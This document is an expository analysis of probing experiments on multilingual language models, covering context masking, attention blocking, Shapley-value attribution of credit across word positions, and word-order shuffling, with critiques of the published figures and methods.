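In mBERT, masking the left context lowers the probe's score by 2.0 points and masking the right context lowers it by 1.3. If the two sides contributed independently, masking both would lower the score by about 3.3 points, but it drops by 4.4. The gap is wider in XLM-RoBERTa, where the separate drops of 1.5 and 0.9 add up to 2.4 and masking both sides lowers the score by 3.9.

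In the sentence "These sheep are old", "sheep" has the same form in the singular and the plural, but "these" and "are" both show that it is plural. If only the left side is masked, the probe can still use "are", and if only the right side is masked, it can still use "these", so removing the evidence requires masking both sides.

As a rough estimate, suppose a probe loses an answer only when the masks cover every clue. In mBERT, sentences with their only clue on the left would account for 2.0 points, and those with their only clue on the right for 1.3. The remaining 1.1 points would come from sentences like the one about the sheep. A probe with no clue still sometimes guesses correctly, so these sentences would make up more than 1.1% of the total, and about 2.2% if every task had two equally common labels.

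The frozen model may also handle the sentence worse simply because four masks around a word are more unusual than two, which could explain some of the excess.

### Why a small drop doesn't mean the context is unused

The masks hide only a small part of the context. An average sentence has about 20 words, so roughly 15 context words are left even when two on each side of the target are masked. A subject six words before a target verb, for example, remains visible.

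The target word can also contain the information that the masks remove. If masks hide "las" and "blancas" in "las casas blancas", a retrained probe can use the final "s" of "casas" without losing accuracy, even if the original probe relied on "las".

Context masking alone would not have distinguished mBERT from the small character-level network that learned only from the probing data. Masking two words on each side lowers the network's accuracy from 85.0% to 83.8%, an even smaller loss than mBERT's, although the network does much worse than mBERT when the target word is masked. The network loses little accuracy because it never learned to get much from the context. mBERT can get a great deal from the context, but it also loses little because the target word and the more distant words supply much of the same information.

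### Case in Hindi, Urdu and the Uralic languages

Averages over 247 tasks also hide some large losses. Context masking causes the largest losses for case, and the pattern differs sharply between language families.

In Hindi and Urdu, masking the two words to the right has an effect of over 20% on case, while masking the two to the left has almost none. The masks on the right hide the postposition, and the noun's form alone often isn't enough to identify its case. Hindi "ghar" ("house") stays the same in "ghar mẽ" ("in the house"), and "kamre" can be either the oblique singular of "room" or the ordinary plural, "rooms".

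The two-word window is just wide enough for adjectives as well. In "baṛe kamre mẽ" ("in the big room"), the postposition is the second word after the adjective "baṛe". (When Acs and colleagues divide credit between positions, most of it goes to these same places.)

They also suggest that the word order of these languages is too complicated for the models. That would not explain why the damage occurs on only one side, but the postposition does.

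Uralic case shows the opposite pattern. Context masking barely changes the results, because the suffix identifies the case whatever the neighbouring words are.

Germanic, Semitic and Slavic languages fall in between. Masking the words to the left has a moderate effect on case, which fits the position of German articles and of prepositions in all three families. Masking the words to the right slightly improves accuracy. Masking can't add information about the label, but it can remove accidental patterns that a probe trained on 2,000 sentences may otherwise pick up from the words after the target. The improvement is small enough that it could also be due to chance.

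### Proper nouns

Probes lose the most accuracy on proper nouns when the surrounding words are masked. Acs and colleagues think this is probably because names carry so little grammatical marking, at least in Slavic languages, where many are indeclinable. Russian "Dyuma" (the novelist Dumas) has the same form in every case, so only the surrounding words show whether he is the subject of the sentence or the owner of something. Other Slavic names take endings, as in "Ivan" and its genitive "Ivana", so the explanation can't cover every name.

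Universal Dependencies labels each part of a multiword name as a separate proper noun, and any part can be the target. If the target is the surname in "Ivana Petrova" (the genitive of "Ivan Petrov"), masking the word to its left hides the first name, which is in the same case. Part of the loss in accuracy may therefore come from hiding the rest of the name. Proper nouns also start from lower accuracies, particularly for gender, so the same loss in points produces a larger effect.

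### Removing the whole context

Researchers can remove the context altogether by probing only the embedding layer. Tenney and colleagues used an early version of this method in *What do you learn from context?* (2019), where they compared probes on the full models with a lexical baseline of probes on vectors that did not depend on the sentence.

In Acs and colleagues' tasks, the embedding layer gives about 80% accuracy for mBERT and 82.2% for XLM-RoBERTa, roughly ten points below the weighted sum of all layers. This loss is much larger than the loss from four masks. One layer of attention raises mBERT to 81.9% but leaves XLM-RoBERTa at 82.2%. Accuracy then rises gradually, and single layers near the top do almost as well as the weighted sum.

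Some of the ten-point improvement may come from the word itself rather than its context. At the embedding layer, the probe receives only the word's last piece, whereas later layers can combine the pieces. For example, Russian "noch'" ("night") is feminine and "den'" ("day") is masculine, but both end in the same letter, the soft sign. If a tokenizer split that letter off, the probe would receive the same vector for both words at the embedding layer. XLM-RoBERTa splits words less often, which probably helps to explain its better result at the embedding layer.

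The other method is to feed the word into the model alone. All the layers then process it, and the pieces can exchange information through attention. The two methods differ in other ways too:

| | Embedding layer | Word fed in alone |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the word that the last piece's vector reflects | Last piece only | All pieces |
| Place in the original sentence | Still present in the position vector | Lost |
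| Processing by the upper layers | None | Complete |
| Input to the model | Normal sentence | Single word, which is unusual |

The embedding layer tends to understate what the word's form provides because it omits most of a long word. Feeding in the whole word by itself avoids this, but the model may process a lone word badly.

### Words with and without their sentences

Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, used isolated words to check how much their probing tasks depended on context. They compared BERT with Sheared-Llama, a 1.3-billion-parameter decoder that, like GPT, can't use the words to the right of the current one. They also tested a version of Sheared-Llama trained further with attention in both directions.

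Two of the tasks concern verbs. Telicity is whether the verb describes an event with a natural end point, as "build a house" does and "sleep" doesn't. Duration separates states from events that take time. In the other two tasks, the probe predicts human ratings of how concrete a word is and how strongly people associate it with senses and bodily actions. For these, the table gives the correlation between predicted and actual ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Each cell lists the result with the sentence, then the result for the word alone.

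| Task | BERT | Sheared-Llama | Sheared-Llama, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telicity (accuracy) | 82.9% / 74.8% | 82.4% / 75.3% | 76.5% / 73.7% |
| Duration (accuracy) | 91.7% / 83.0% | 90.7% / 83.6% | 87.5% / 83.2% |
| Concreteness (correlation) | 0.82 / 0.71 | 0.82 / 0.73 | 0.72 / 0.70 |
| Senses and actions (correlation) | 0.67 / 0.54 | 0.64 / 0.59 | 0.58 / 0.57 |

Every result in the table is worse without context, though most of the performance remains. On a second measure, rank correlation, the bidirectional model did slightly better without context on the task about senses and actions (0.53 against 0.50). That task had only 90 test sentences, so this difference may well be due to chance.

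The telicity result for ordinary Sheared-Llama is hard to explain through context alone. In English, the object often decides whether an event has an end point: "ate an apple" has one and "ate apples" doesn't. The object normally follows the verb, so a decoder can't use it when representing the verb. Yet given the full sentence, Sheared-Llama does about as well as BERT, and it also loses about seven points when the verb is alone. The loss must come either from removing the words before the verb or from the fact that a one-word input is unusual.

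Feng and colleagues also used Klafka and Ettinger's five-word sentences, such as "The lawyer questioned the judge", to test whether the object's animacy could be predicted from each word's vector. With BERT, the four words before the object gave between 87% and 95% accuracy. With Sheared-Llama, they gave between 50% and 54%, which is about chance, because their vectors could not include the object. The object's own vector gave 100%.

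Allowing attention in both directions raised Sheared-Llama's results at those four words to between 85% and 99.5%. It also weakened the use of earlier words. Accuracy on the subject's animacy, measured at the last word of the sentence, fell from 94.3% to 76.6%. When the researchers gave the models each word alone, accuracy dropped to about 50% in all three models for every word except the one with the property. This confirms that the other words' vectors had obtained the information from the sentence.

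### What a neutral sentence adds

The drop for an isolated word measures the value of context only if the model processes lone words as well as words in sentences. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) report results in *Where meaning lives* that make this doubtful. They probed ten models for 58 properties of English words, including frequency, concreteness and emotional tone. Five of the models, such as BERT Large, have attention in both directions, and the other five are decoders with 14 to 32 billion parameters.

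They obtained each word's vector in three ways:

- from the word alone,
- from the word in a fixed template, "What is the meaning of the word [word]?",
- from the average over 50 sentences that contained the word, taken from web text.

A linear probe then predicted the word's ratings from these vectors. Tikhomirova and Wulff scored it by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the ratings that it could predict for words outside its training data. They also trained probes on randomly shuffled ratings and subtracted the resulting score:

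$$R^2_{\text{selective}} = R^2_{\text{real}} - R^2_{\text{shuffled}}$$

Putting the words in context raised this score for all 58 properties, by a median of 0.112. Averaging over natural sentences worked better than using the template, but the template also consistently worked better than isolated words.

The template's success is surprising because every word appears in the same sentence, so the other words give the probe no information about whether "lemon" is more concrete than "justice". Any improvement over isolated words must come from how the model processes a word within a sentence. Tikhomirova and Wulff accordingly warn that a lower score for isolated words means only that the information is less accessible to a linear probe, not that it is missing.

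The losses in the table for BERT and Sheared-Llama may therefore exaggerate how much the sentences contributed. A neutral template would be a better baseline, at least for word meanings, because it would remove clues about the particular word while still giving the model something like normal text. It is unclear whether the same holds for case or tense, because none of the 58 properties depends on how a sentence uses the word.

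Comparing isolated words with words in context at a single layer can also favour one kind of input over the other. In Tikhomirova and Wulff's experiments, isolated words tended to reach their best scores later in the network than words in context, and the final layer was never the best for any combination of model and property. Feng and colleagues took all their vectors from the final layer.

### Masking by grammatical relation

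Masking a window of two words ignores sentence structure, so it may hide an unimportant adverb and leave the subject visible. In the seminar slides *Indirect Probing Experiments*, Hamerlik (2024), one of Acs's co-authors, instead chooses which words to mask by their grammatical relation to the target. These relations come from Universal Dependencies, which links, for example, a verb to its subject or a noun to its adjective.

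On average, masking words chosen by their relation to the target lowered accuracy less than masking the two-word windows did. Masking random words had the smallest effect. But these comparisons leave the target visible, so if a verb shows its own number, masking its subject may not change accuracy.

Hamerlik avoids this by hiding the target first, then also hiding a related word and measuring the additional loss. That loss indicates what the related word contributed while the target was hidden. In "The dogs ▢ loudly", the masked verb could be "bark" or "barked", but "dogs" shows that it is plural. Hiding "dogs" too removes that evidence.

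| Hidden along with the target | Additional loss |
|---|---|
| Subject | 10.46% |
| Adjective modifying the target | about 6% |
| Determiner, such as "the" or "these" | about 5% |
| Noun modifying the target, gender tasks | about 5% |
| Noun modifying the target, tense tasks | about 6% |

The slides do not show whether these figures are percentage points or shares of the accuracy with only the target hidden. If that accuracy were 76%, the loss for subjects would be 10.46 points on the first reading and about 8 on the second. The slides also list the work as ongoing, so the figures are preliminary and unpublished.

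The order is plausible for agreement, with the subject mattering most. The last row is harder to explain by agreement, because verbs don't agree with nouns in tense. Hiding a second word may do some damage just by leaving the model less of the sentence to use, and if so, part of every figure in the table has nothing to do with agreement. Hiding the target together with a randomly chosen word would show how large that part is.

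### Blocking attention to the context

Mask tokens are not the only way to hide words. Researchers can leave the original words in the input and prevent the model from using them. In each attention layer, position $i$ gives position $j$ a weight based on a comparison score $s_{ij}$. Blocking adds a switch $m_j$, which is 0 for a blocked position and 1 for any other:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{m_j \exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_k m_k \exp(s_{ik})}$$

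A blocked word gets an attention weight of zero, and the remaining weights still sum to one. The block has to apply at every position and in every layer. If it applied only at the target's position, information from a blocked noun could reach another word's position in one layer and the target's in the next.

A mask token remains part of the sentence. The model forms a guess about the missing word at that position, and that guess can influence the target's representation. Blocking removes this influence but leaves a gap in the sequence of position vectors, so the model can in principle detect how much text is missing. Such gaps are also unfamiliar input, although Hase and colleagues found that blocking worked well for the classifiers they tested.

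Zhang and colleagues used this method in their study of Chinese classifiers, the words that stand between a numeral and a noun. Blocking the noun had lowered BERT's accuracy by 29.1 points. Blocking only the words after the noun lowered it by 1.4 points, from 62.31% to 60.92%. Blocking everything after the classifier, including the noun, lowered it by 36.7 points, to 25.59%.

That is more than the sum of the separate losses, 30.5 points, which is similar to the result for two-sided masks in mBERT. When the noun is masked, the words after it become more useful because they may indicate what the noun was. The wider block also covers any adjectives between the classifier and the noun, which could explain some of the difference.

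In Zhang and colleagues' results, blocking the preceding words lowered the score by only about four points, which doesn't support their conclusion that it causes a sharp decline. The large drops came from blocking the noun and from blocking the whole right-hand context, which a decoder can't use when it processes the classifier.

The classifier itself was hidden throughout this experiment. To use the method with a probe, researchers could keep the target word visible, block attention to all the other words and train the probe on the resulting vectors. The word's pieces could still exchange information, and the word would keep its original position in the sentence. Neither probing the embedding layer nor giving the model the word in isolation allows both.

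## Dividing the credit between word positions with Shapley values

The masking results don't show how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the target word and how much from its context. The average accuracies for mBERT are as follows.

| What the probe can use | Accuracy | Gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 41.0% | – |
| Word only | about 80% | 39.0 points |
| Context only | 75.8% | 34.8 points |
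| Both | 90.4% | 49.4 points |

The separate gains from the word and the context add up to 73.8 points, but the joint gain is only 49.4. The two gains overlap by 24.4 points, so the word's share depends on how researchers measure it. Revealing the word when everything else is hidden raises accuracy by 39.0 points, or 79% of the joint gain, which includes the whole overlap. Hiding the word when everything else is visible lowers accuracy by only 14.6 points, or 30% of the joint gain, because this measure leaves the overlap out.

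### The two-player case

In the early 1950s, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide such a total among players who earn it together in a game. A player's Shapley value is the average amount the player adds over all the orders in which the players could join. With the word and the context as the players, there are only two orders.

| Order | Credit to the word | Credit to the context |
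|---|---|---|
| Word first, then context | 39.0 | 10.4 |
| Context first, then word | 14.6 | 34.8 |
| Average | 26.8 | 22.6 |

Shapley values assign 26.8 of the 49.4 points (54%) to the target word and 22.6 (46%) to its context. Each share is what only that side provides plus half of the overlap.

These figures are only an illustration, because the 80% comes from probes on the embedding layer, which use just the last piece of the word. Treating the whole context as one player can also change the result.

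Two words can also get equal credit for opposite reasons. In Spanish "las casas" ("the houses"), the article and the noun are each enough to show the plural, so whichever is added first gets all the credit, and each gets half on average. If a label can be worked out only from two words together, whichever is added second gets all the credit, and each again gets half on average. The Shapley values are the same in both cases, but masking just one of the words hides the label only in the second, so the values need to be read alongside the masking results.

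### Nine positions and 512 combinations

Acs and colleagues divide each sentence into nine positions: the target word, each of the three words on either side of it, all the words further left as one group, and all the words further right as another. "Left" means earlier in the sentence, even in languages written from right to left, such as Arabic and Urdu.

A position is present when its words are visible and absent when mask tokens replace them. With nine positions there are $2^9 = 512$ combinations, ranging from the complete sentence to a row of masks. The Shapley value of position $i$ is

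$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(8-|S|)!}{9!}\,\bigl(v(S+i) - v(S)\bigr)$$

The sum runs over every set $S$ of the other eight positions, including the empty set. $|S|$ is the number of positions in $S$, $v(S)$ is the score when only those positions are visible, and $S+i$ is the same set with position $i$ added. The difference in the large brackets is what position $i$ adds to the score. Nine positions can join in $9!$, or 362,880, different orders, and the fraction is the share of them in which exactly the positions in $S$ come before $i$. The 512 combinations cover all these orders because the score depends only on which words are visible.

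The researchers trained a new probe for every combination. They count 512 experiments for each task and model, which makes 126,464 probes per language model across all tasks. *Morphology in the Age of Pre-trained Language Models* (Ács, 2025), a dissertation that includes the same study, describes retraining the probe on the modified sentences. The Shapley values therefore measure how much different parts of the sentence contribute to what newly trained probes can recover, not why one probe gives the answers it does.

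Each of these probes had only one training run, compared with ten for the other perturbations. However, each Shapley value combines all 512 accuracies, which reduces the noise from using single runs. If the runs vary independently, this noise gives a Shapley value about a quarter of the standard deviation of a single accuracy. Averaging is less effective at reducing the error from having only 200 test sentences, because every combination is tested on the same ones.

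Half of the combinations leave at most four of the nine positions visible, so some low accuracies may reflect unfamiliar input as well as missing information.

### Two slips in the published method

Tasks differ in how far a probe can improve on guessing, so the score needs a common scale. It should be 0 when every word is hidden and 100 when every word is visible:

$$v(S) = 100 \cdot \frac{A_S - A_{\text{masked}}}{A_{\text{normal}} - A_{\text{masked}}}$$

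$A_S$ is the accuracy with the positions in $S$ visible, $A_{\text{masked}}$ is the accuracy on fully masked sentences, and $A_{\text{normal}}$ is the accuracy on normal ones. Acs and colleagues print a formula that subtracts this whole expression from 100. If $S$ is the set of visible positions, as their text defines it, the complete sentence would score 0 and the fully masked one 100, so every Shapley value would have the wrong sign.

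The printed formula works if $S$ is the set of hidden positions. It then measures the loss from hiding them and gives the same Shapley values as the version above. Since the reported value for the target is large and positive, the mistake is probably only in the notation. The same mistake appears in the preprint, the journal article and the dissertation.

They also claim too much when they write that adding two players to a coalition improves it by exactly the sum of their Shapley values. Suppose that any one of the three words in "las casas blancas" is enough to show the plural. Each word then has a Shapley value of a third of the total, so by their rule revealing two words would earn two thirds of the score, but it earns the full score. The values are guaranteed to add up only for the complete set, where their sum must be 100.

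The Shapley value does have a special status, because it is the only division that satisfies four conditions:

- The values add up to the total.
- Players who always contribute the same amount get the same credit.
- A player who never changes the score gets nothing.
- If two games are added together, each player's values also add.

These conditions are a good reason to use Shapley values to divide credit. But a Shapley value is still an average over many artificial sentences, not a prediction of what happens when one word is removed from a normal sentence.

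### How much credit the target gets

Averaged over the 247 tasks, the target word gets more than half of the credit in both language models. The table also includes the small character-level network trained only on the probing data.

| Model | Target | Left context | Right context | Whole context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 58.9% | 24.3% | 16.7% | 41.1% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 54.4% | 27.0% | 18.6% | 45.6% |
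| Character-level network | 79.0% | 15.7% | 5.3% | 21.0% |

Shapley values assign more credit to the context in XLM-RoBERTa than in mBERT, which fits XLM-RoBERTa's higher accuracy when the target is masked. The character-level network can get much less from the context, so the target word receives most of the credit.

For mBERT, the target's share is about five points higher than in the two-player illustration. Part of the difference may come from the embedding layer, which understates what the word provides. The character-level network avoids this problem because Ács also trained a version on the target word alone. That version reached 81.5%, compared with 60.2% for the context alone and 85.0% for both. If guessing again gives 41.0%, the two-player split is 74% for the word and 26% for the context. The nine-position calculation gives 79% and 21%, so the word's share is still about five points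 higher.

Merging the context positions into one player could produce this gap. If the target's contribution shrank by the same amount each time a context position was revealed, merging them would not change its share. The larger share with nine positions suggests that the target keeps most of its value until much of the context is visible. A few context words surrounded by masks may carry little information about the label, or the models may use them badly. The averaging also differs, because Acs and colleagues calculate shares for each task before averaging them, while the two-player shares are calculated from average accuracies.

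The credit falls quickly with distance from the target. On average, the word immediately after the target gets 10.4% and the next one gets 2.9%. All the words at least four places away, about a dozen in an average sentence, together get 11.2% in XLM-RoBERTa and 11.0% in mBERT. Acs and colleagues see this as support for the common practice of listing a word's occurrences in a concordance with about three words on each side. That window is reasonable for the average case, but a verb with a distant subject may still depend on a word outside it.

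The share also depends on the type of task. The context contributes more for adjectives and proper nouns than for common nouns and verbs. Among the four grammatical features, the target gets the most credit for tense, which agrees with the large losses for verbs under target masking.

### Tasks where a neighbouring word matters most

The target word gets the largest share in 219 of the 247 tasks. The word just before it gets the largest share in 16 tasks, and the word just after it in 11. In the remaining task, Hindi adjective case, the largest share goes to the second word after the target.

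In the Hindi and Urdu case tasks, the Shapley values identify the usual position of the postposition without using any information about grammatical relations. However, Acs and colleagues give two sets of figures for these tasks, and both remain in the journal version.

| Case task | Most informative position | First figure | Second figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi proper nouns | Next word | 72–73% | 64.9% |
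| Urdu proper nouns | Next word | 72–73% | 68.5% |
| Hindi adjectives | Second word after | 59% | 82% |
| Hindi nouns | Next word | – | 67.7% |
| Urdu nouns | Next word | – | 64.4% |

Rounding can't explain the difference for adjectives. The same word matters most in both sets, so the grammatical explanation still holds, but the exact shares are unreliable.

In the first set, the target's own share for Hindi proper nouns is −12%, which means that revealing the name lowered accuracy on average. This can happen because the target names in the test set are never targets in training. A probe may learn spelling patterns from the training names that mislead it on the test names, and masking a name hides its spelling.

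Arabic and Irish noun case depend most on the preceding word. Acs and colleagues connect this with the two languages' usual verb-first word order, and add that a preceding verb or preposition partly determines Arabic case. Arabic spelling probably matters too, because many case endings are short vowels, which ordinary writing leaves out. In "fī al-bayt" ("in the house"), the preposition shows that the noun is genitive, but the written noun looks the same in the other cases.

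German is unusual for its language family because the target word gets the most credit in only four of its ten tasks. The case tasks rely more on the left context, where the article stands. For the gender and number of adjectives, the next word, often the noun, matters most. The adjective form "alten" ("old") appears in both "den alten Mann" ("the old man", as an object) and "der alten Frau" ("of the old woman"), so the ending alone doesn't show the gender.

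To compare whole patterns, Acs and colleagues express the nine values as fractions of one and add up the absolute differences between them. Moving a tenth of the credit from one position to another produces a distance of 0.2. The average distance between a task and the overall mean is 0.492, which means about a quarter of the credit is in different positions. The patterns for the same task in mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa differ by only 0.206 on average, so the task matters more than the choice between these two models. Both are masked language models of the same depth, however, and a very different model might vary more.

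Knowing the grammatical feature is also more useful than knowing the language. Tasks are on average 0.25 from the mean for their feature and 0.26 from the mean for their part of speech, but 0.37 from the mean for their language. The comparison is biased in favour of language, because many languages have few tasks. Armenian has only one, so that task's distance from its language mean is zero.

### Why the left context gets more credit

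In both language models, the left context gets about 45% more credit than the right. The study's text gives this figure as about 40%, but the ratios in its table are 1.455 and 1.452. The left context gets more credit in 172 of the 247 tasks, or about 70%.

Acs and colleagues report a $p$-value of $6.26 \cdot 10^{-5}$ for this count, but a sign test on 172 out of 247 gives a probability of roughly one in a billion if each task is equally likely to favour either side. Both figures treat the tasks as independent, which they are not, since many come from the same language or from closely related ones. The left advantage is clear in these tasks, but its significance for languages in general is much harder to calculate.

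The architecture gives earlier words no more weight than later ones, so the researchers conclude that the asymmetry must come from language. But training can also create a preference. If earlier words are generally more helpful for predicting hidden words, perhaps because of vocabulary rather than grammar, a model may become better at using information from the left. A probe could then recover more from that side even when both sides contain equally good grammatical clues.

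They also point out that models with random weights show no left advantage. This can't settle the question, because masking or shuffling changes the accuracy of those models by less than one percentage point, and models that barely use the context won't show an advantage for either side of it.

The character-level network provides better evidence because it has a different design and no previous training on other text. Its left context still gets three times as much credit as its right, and a preference learned from predicting hidden words can't explain that. The advantage must come from the probing data or from how the network processes it.

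The second possibility is worth considering because the network is less symmetric in use than in design. It reads the sentence once in each direction, and in 82% of tasks the classifier takes the output at the target's last character. By then, the forward pass has read the left context and the whole target word, while the backward pass has read the right context and only the last character of the target. The right context is closer, which should help the network retain it, but only the forward pass has combined its context with the complete word. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger. Taking the output at the first character in every task would reverse the arrangement and show whether it matters.

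The Hindi and Urdu results also make a strong left preference in the pretrained models less likely. When the grammar places the evidence after the target, the models represent it well enough for the next word to receive about two thirds of the credit. A weaker preference could still enlarge the left advantage in other languages, but on balance the languages themselves explain that advantage more convincingly than the models alone.

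It is still unclear which features of language create the asymmetry. Most of the 42 languages are Indo-European, and in many of them articles and prepositions come before the noun. Acs and colleagues acknowledge that a more balanced sample might give a different result. Punctuation may also contribute, since Universal Dependencies counts it as separate words. A noun at the end of a sentence often has only a full stop to its right, which carries no information about the noun's number or case. Repeating the calculation on targets with at least four ordinary words on each side would test whether punctuation matters.

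The choice of targets probably matters even more, because none of the tasks has articles as targets. In "las casas", the target can be "casas", which has a useful clue on its left, but never "las", which would have one on its right. The agreement between the two words therefore adds only to the left side's credit.

This also weakens Acs and colleagues' suggestion, based on the asymmetry, that grammatical features spread mainly forward, from earlier words to later ones. The article in "las casas" takes its number and gender from the noun that follows, so the grammatical influence runs backward even though the information for a probe on "casas" comes from the left. Their definition of a target deliberately ignores which word controls the agreement. The Shapley values can locate the evidence for a label without showing which word determined the other's form.

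## Shuffling the word order

Unlike masking, which removes words from a sentence, shuffling keeps all the words and changes only their order. It therefore tests how much a probe's accuracy depends on word order.

Shuffling usually separates words that belong together and rarely leaves a grammatical sentence, so the model has to process input unlike almost anything in its training text. On average, only about one pair of neighbouring words stays together in its original order after a random shuffle, however long the sentence is. (In the shuffled sentence about Hermione's letter, two pairs do: "he ripped" and "it out".) In a 20-word sentence, a word within two places of the target has about a one-in-five chance of being that close afterwards.

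Acs and colleagues' description of the shuffling differs from their example on whether the target word stays in place, but this probably matters little for the averages. If the target stays in the middle of a 20-word sentence, a given context word has a 21% chance of landing within two places of it, compared with 19.5% if the target moves too.

### What the words reveal without their order

A reader can sometimes work out which words belonged together before shuffling. Suppose the probe must predict the number of "sheep" in "This sheep ignored those dogs". In any order, "those" has to go with "dogs", which leaves "this" for "sheep", so "sheep" is singular. This reasoning fails for "This sheep ignored those fish" because both nouns look the same in the singular and the plural, so either could be the singular one after shuffling.

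Word meanings can also help identify the subject when word order is missing. *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order* (Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald, 2022) describes earlier experiments in English and Russian in which people saw the words of a simple clause without their order and could usually tell which of two nouns was the subject. For example, a reader given "chef", "onion" and "chopped" can infer that the chef chopped the onion.

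A small loss of accuracy after shuffling therefore doesn't show that the model ignores word order when it processes a normal sentence.

### How much accuracy the probes lose

Averaged over the 247 tasks, shuffling costs the two language models slightly less than six points. The table also includes the character-level network.

| Model | Normal order | Shuffled | Effect | Share of the gain over guessing lost |
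|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 90.4% | 84.6% | 6.7% | 12% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 91.8% | 86.1% | 6.4% | 11% |
| Character-level network | 85.0% | 83.4% | 3.2% | 4% |

Shuffling hurts performance much less than masking the target word, which is consistent with the large share of the credit that the target word receives. But shuffling removes most of the pretrained models' advantage over the character-level network. mBERT leads the network by 5.4 points on normal sentences but by only 1.2 on shuffled ones, and XLM-RoBERTa's lead shrinks from 6.8 points to 2.7. Much of what pretraining adds in these tasks seems to depend on word order.

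That comparison is a little unfair to the language models, because the researchers trained the whole character-level network on the shuffled sentences. mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa stayed frozen, so only their probes could adapt to the shuffling.

The averages combine tasks that shuffling barely affects with others that it affects strongly. Shuffling has little or no effect on verbs, whose tense and number usually show in their own endings. It harms case tasks most and, among parts of speech, adjectives. The loss for adjectives must come mainly from case, since Acs and colleagues find only small effects on adjective gender and number. In "las casas blancas", for example, all three words are feminine and plural in any order, and "blancas" shows both features by itself.

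The differences between language families are largely the reverse of those under target masking. Uralic languages lose a lot of accuracy when the target is masked but almost none when the words are shuffled, because a Finnish or Hungarian case suffix moves with its noun. Hindi and Urdu lose little from target masking but more than any other family from shuffling.

Shuffling can remove the evidence for a noun's case, as in Hindi "laṛkī ghar mẽ hai" ("the girl is in the house"). The postposition "mẽ" ("in") puts "ghar" ("house") in the oblique case, but neither noun changes its form in the singular. After a shuffle, "mẽ" remains but no longer stands after "ghar", and the only clue to which noun is oblique is that a girl is more likely to be in a house than the reverse. If each noun could plausibly contain the other, this clue would disappear too.

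Basque and the Baltic and Romance languages also lose more from target masking than from shuffling. The ranking of families is again less certain than the contrast between the two extremes.

Acs and colleagues also clustered languages by the effects of all five perturbations. They ran a clustering algorithm 100 times, with three to eight groups each time, and counted how often each pair of languages were in the same group. Hindi and Urdu almost always formed a group of their own, German rarely joined the other Germanic languages, and the Uralic languages formed a strong cluster with Basque and Turkish.

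The Uralic cluster is weaker evidence than it looks. Many languages lack some of the tasks, and the researchers filled each gap with the average for that column. The Uralic languages, Basque and Turkish all lack grammatical gender, so they received identical values in every gender column. Gender columns make up 20 of the 70, which makes these languages look more alike regardless of how the perturbations affected their other tasks. Hindi and Urdu both have gender, so this problem doesn't explain their cluster.

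### Lost order and lost neighbours

Shuffling a sentence changes its word order, but it can also separate the target word from its neighbours, such as a noun from its article. Acs and colleagues report that the effects of shuffling correlate closely with those of masking two words on each side of the target. Shuffling lowers mBERT's score by 5.8 points, and this masking lowers it by 4.4. This suggests that much of the drop from shuffling comes from separating the target from the words next to it.

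The correlation isn't conclusive, though. Finnish case depends little on context and Hindi case depends on it heavily, so almost any damage to the context will lower the probe's performance more on Hindi. The effects of two perturbations can therefore correlate across tasks even if one harms the probe by removing neighbouring words and the other by changing their order.

Shuffling can't work in quite the same way as masking the neighbours, because it leaves them in the sentence. Attention can reach a word at any distance, so mBERT could in principle still find a noun's article. It may fail because articles in its training text were nearly always close to their nouns. A shuffle can also put a misleading word next to the target, such as a plural article beside a singular noun, whereas a mask token has no grammatical number. Misleading neighbours could account for some of the extra 1.4 points.

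Two milder shuffles would help separate the explanations. The first would keep the target and its two neighbours on each side in order and shuffle only the rest of the sentence. If accuracy barely fell, the loss under a full shuffle would come mostly from disrupting those five words. The second would shuffle only those five words, keeping the neighbours close but changing their order. Acs and colleagues did neither, so their 5.8-point loss combines the effects of lost order, lost neighbours and unfamiliar input.

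### Restoring a masked word in a shuffled sentence

Shuffling looks far more damaging when the model has to predict a missing word. In *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026) tested mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa on English, German, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, without training a probe. They took up to 400 sentences per language from Universal Dependencies and masked one content word in each, using one mask token for every piece of the word. They then shuffled the sentence, including the mask, and had the model predict the word, counting an answer as correct only if every piece was right.

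They shuffled the sentences in three ways:

- The full shuffle moves all words at random and leaves only punctuation in place.
- The partial shuffle moves only content words, such as nouns and verbs, and leaves function words such as "the" where they were.
- The head swap exchanges a word with one that depends on it grammatically, such as a verb with its object, and does this for each such head in turn.

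The table shows the percentage of masked words that each model restored.

| Language | Model | Normal order | Partial shuffle | Head swap | Full shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | mBERT | 21.9 | 12.3 | 6.0 | 1.6 |
| | XLM-RoBERTa | 30.3 | 16.6 | 7.9 | 0.6 |
| German | mBERT | 14.3 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 1.3 |
| | XLM-RoBERTa | 33.8 | 19.5 | 16.8 | 1.3 |
| Spanish | mBERT | 25.1 | 14.3 | 6.3 | 1.3 |
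| | XLM-RoBERTa | 33.8 | 17.5 | 10.0 | 1.3 |
| Russian | mBERT | 27.6 | 11.9 | 6.3 | 0.8 |
| | XLM-RoBERTa | 29.3 | 14.7 | 7.8 | 1.3 |
| Chinese | mBERT | 44.3 | 22.3 | 13.3 | 2.3 |
| | XLM-RoBERTa | 32.5 | 15.0 | 11.0 | 2.5 |

A full shuffle removes more than 90% of the original accuracy in every row. Accuracy stays at or below 6.7% in every language even when an answer counts as correct if the word is among the model's five best guesses. Russian accuracy also collapses, even though the language's case endings show who did what in any word order.

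Feldman and colleagues conclude that the order of heads and their dependents matters especially in English, where the head swap does more damage than the partial shuffle. But the head swap also moves more words in English, 45.5% against 16% for the partial shuffle. A fair comparison would move equal numbers of words. The gap is smaller in German, 34% against 17%, which may be part of why the two alterations do similar damage there.

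### The floor under the scores

Feldman and colleagues warn that scores this close to zero can't support fine comparisons. After a full shuffle, mBERT gets roughly two to seven answers right out of about 300 sentences per language, too few to rank the languages meaningfully. In Turkish, which they report separately, the models do so badly on normal sentences that shuffling sometimes appears to help.

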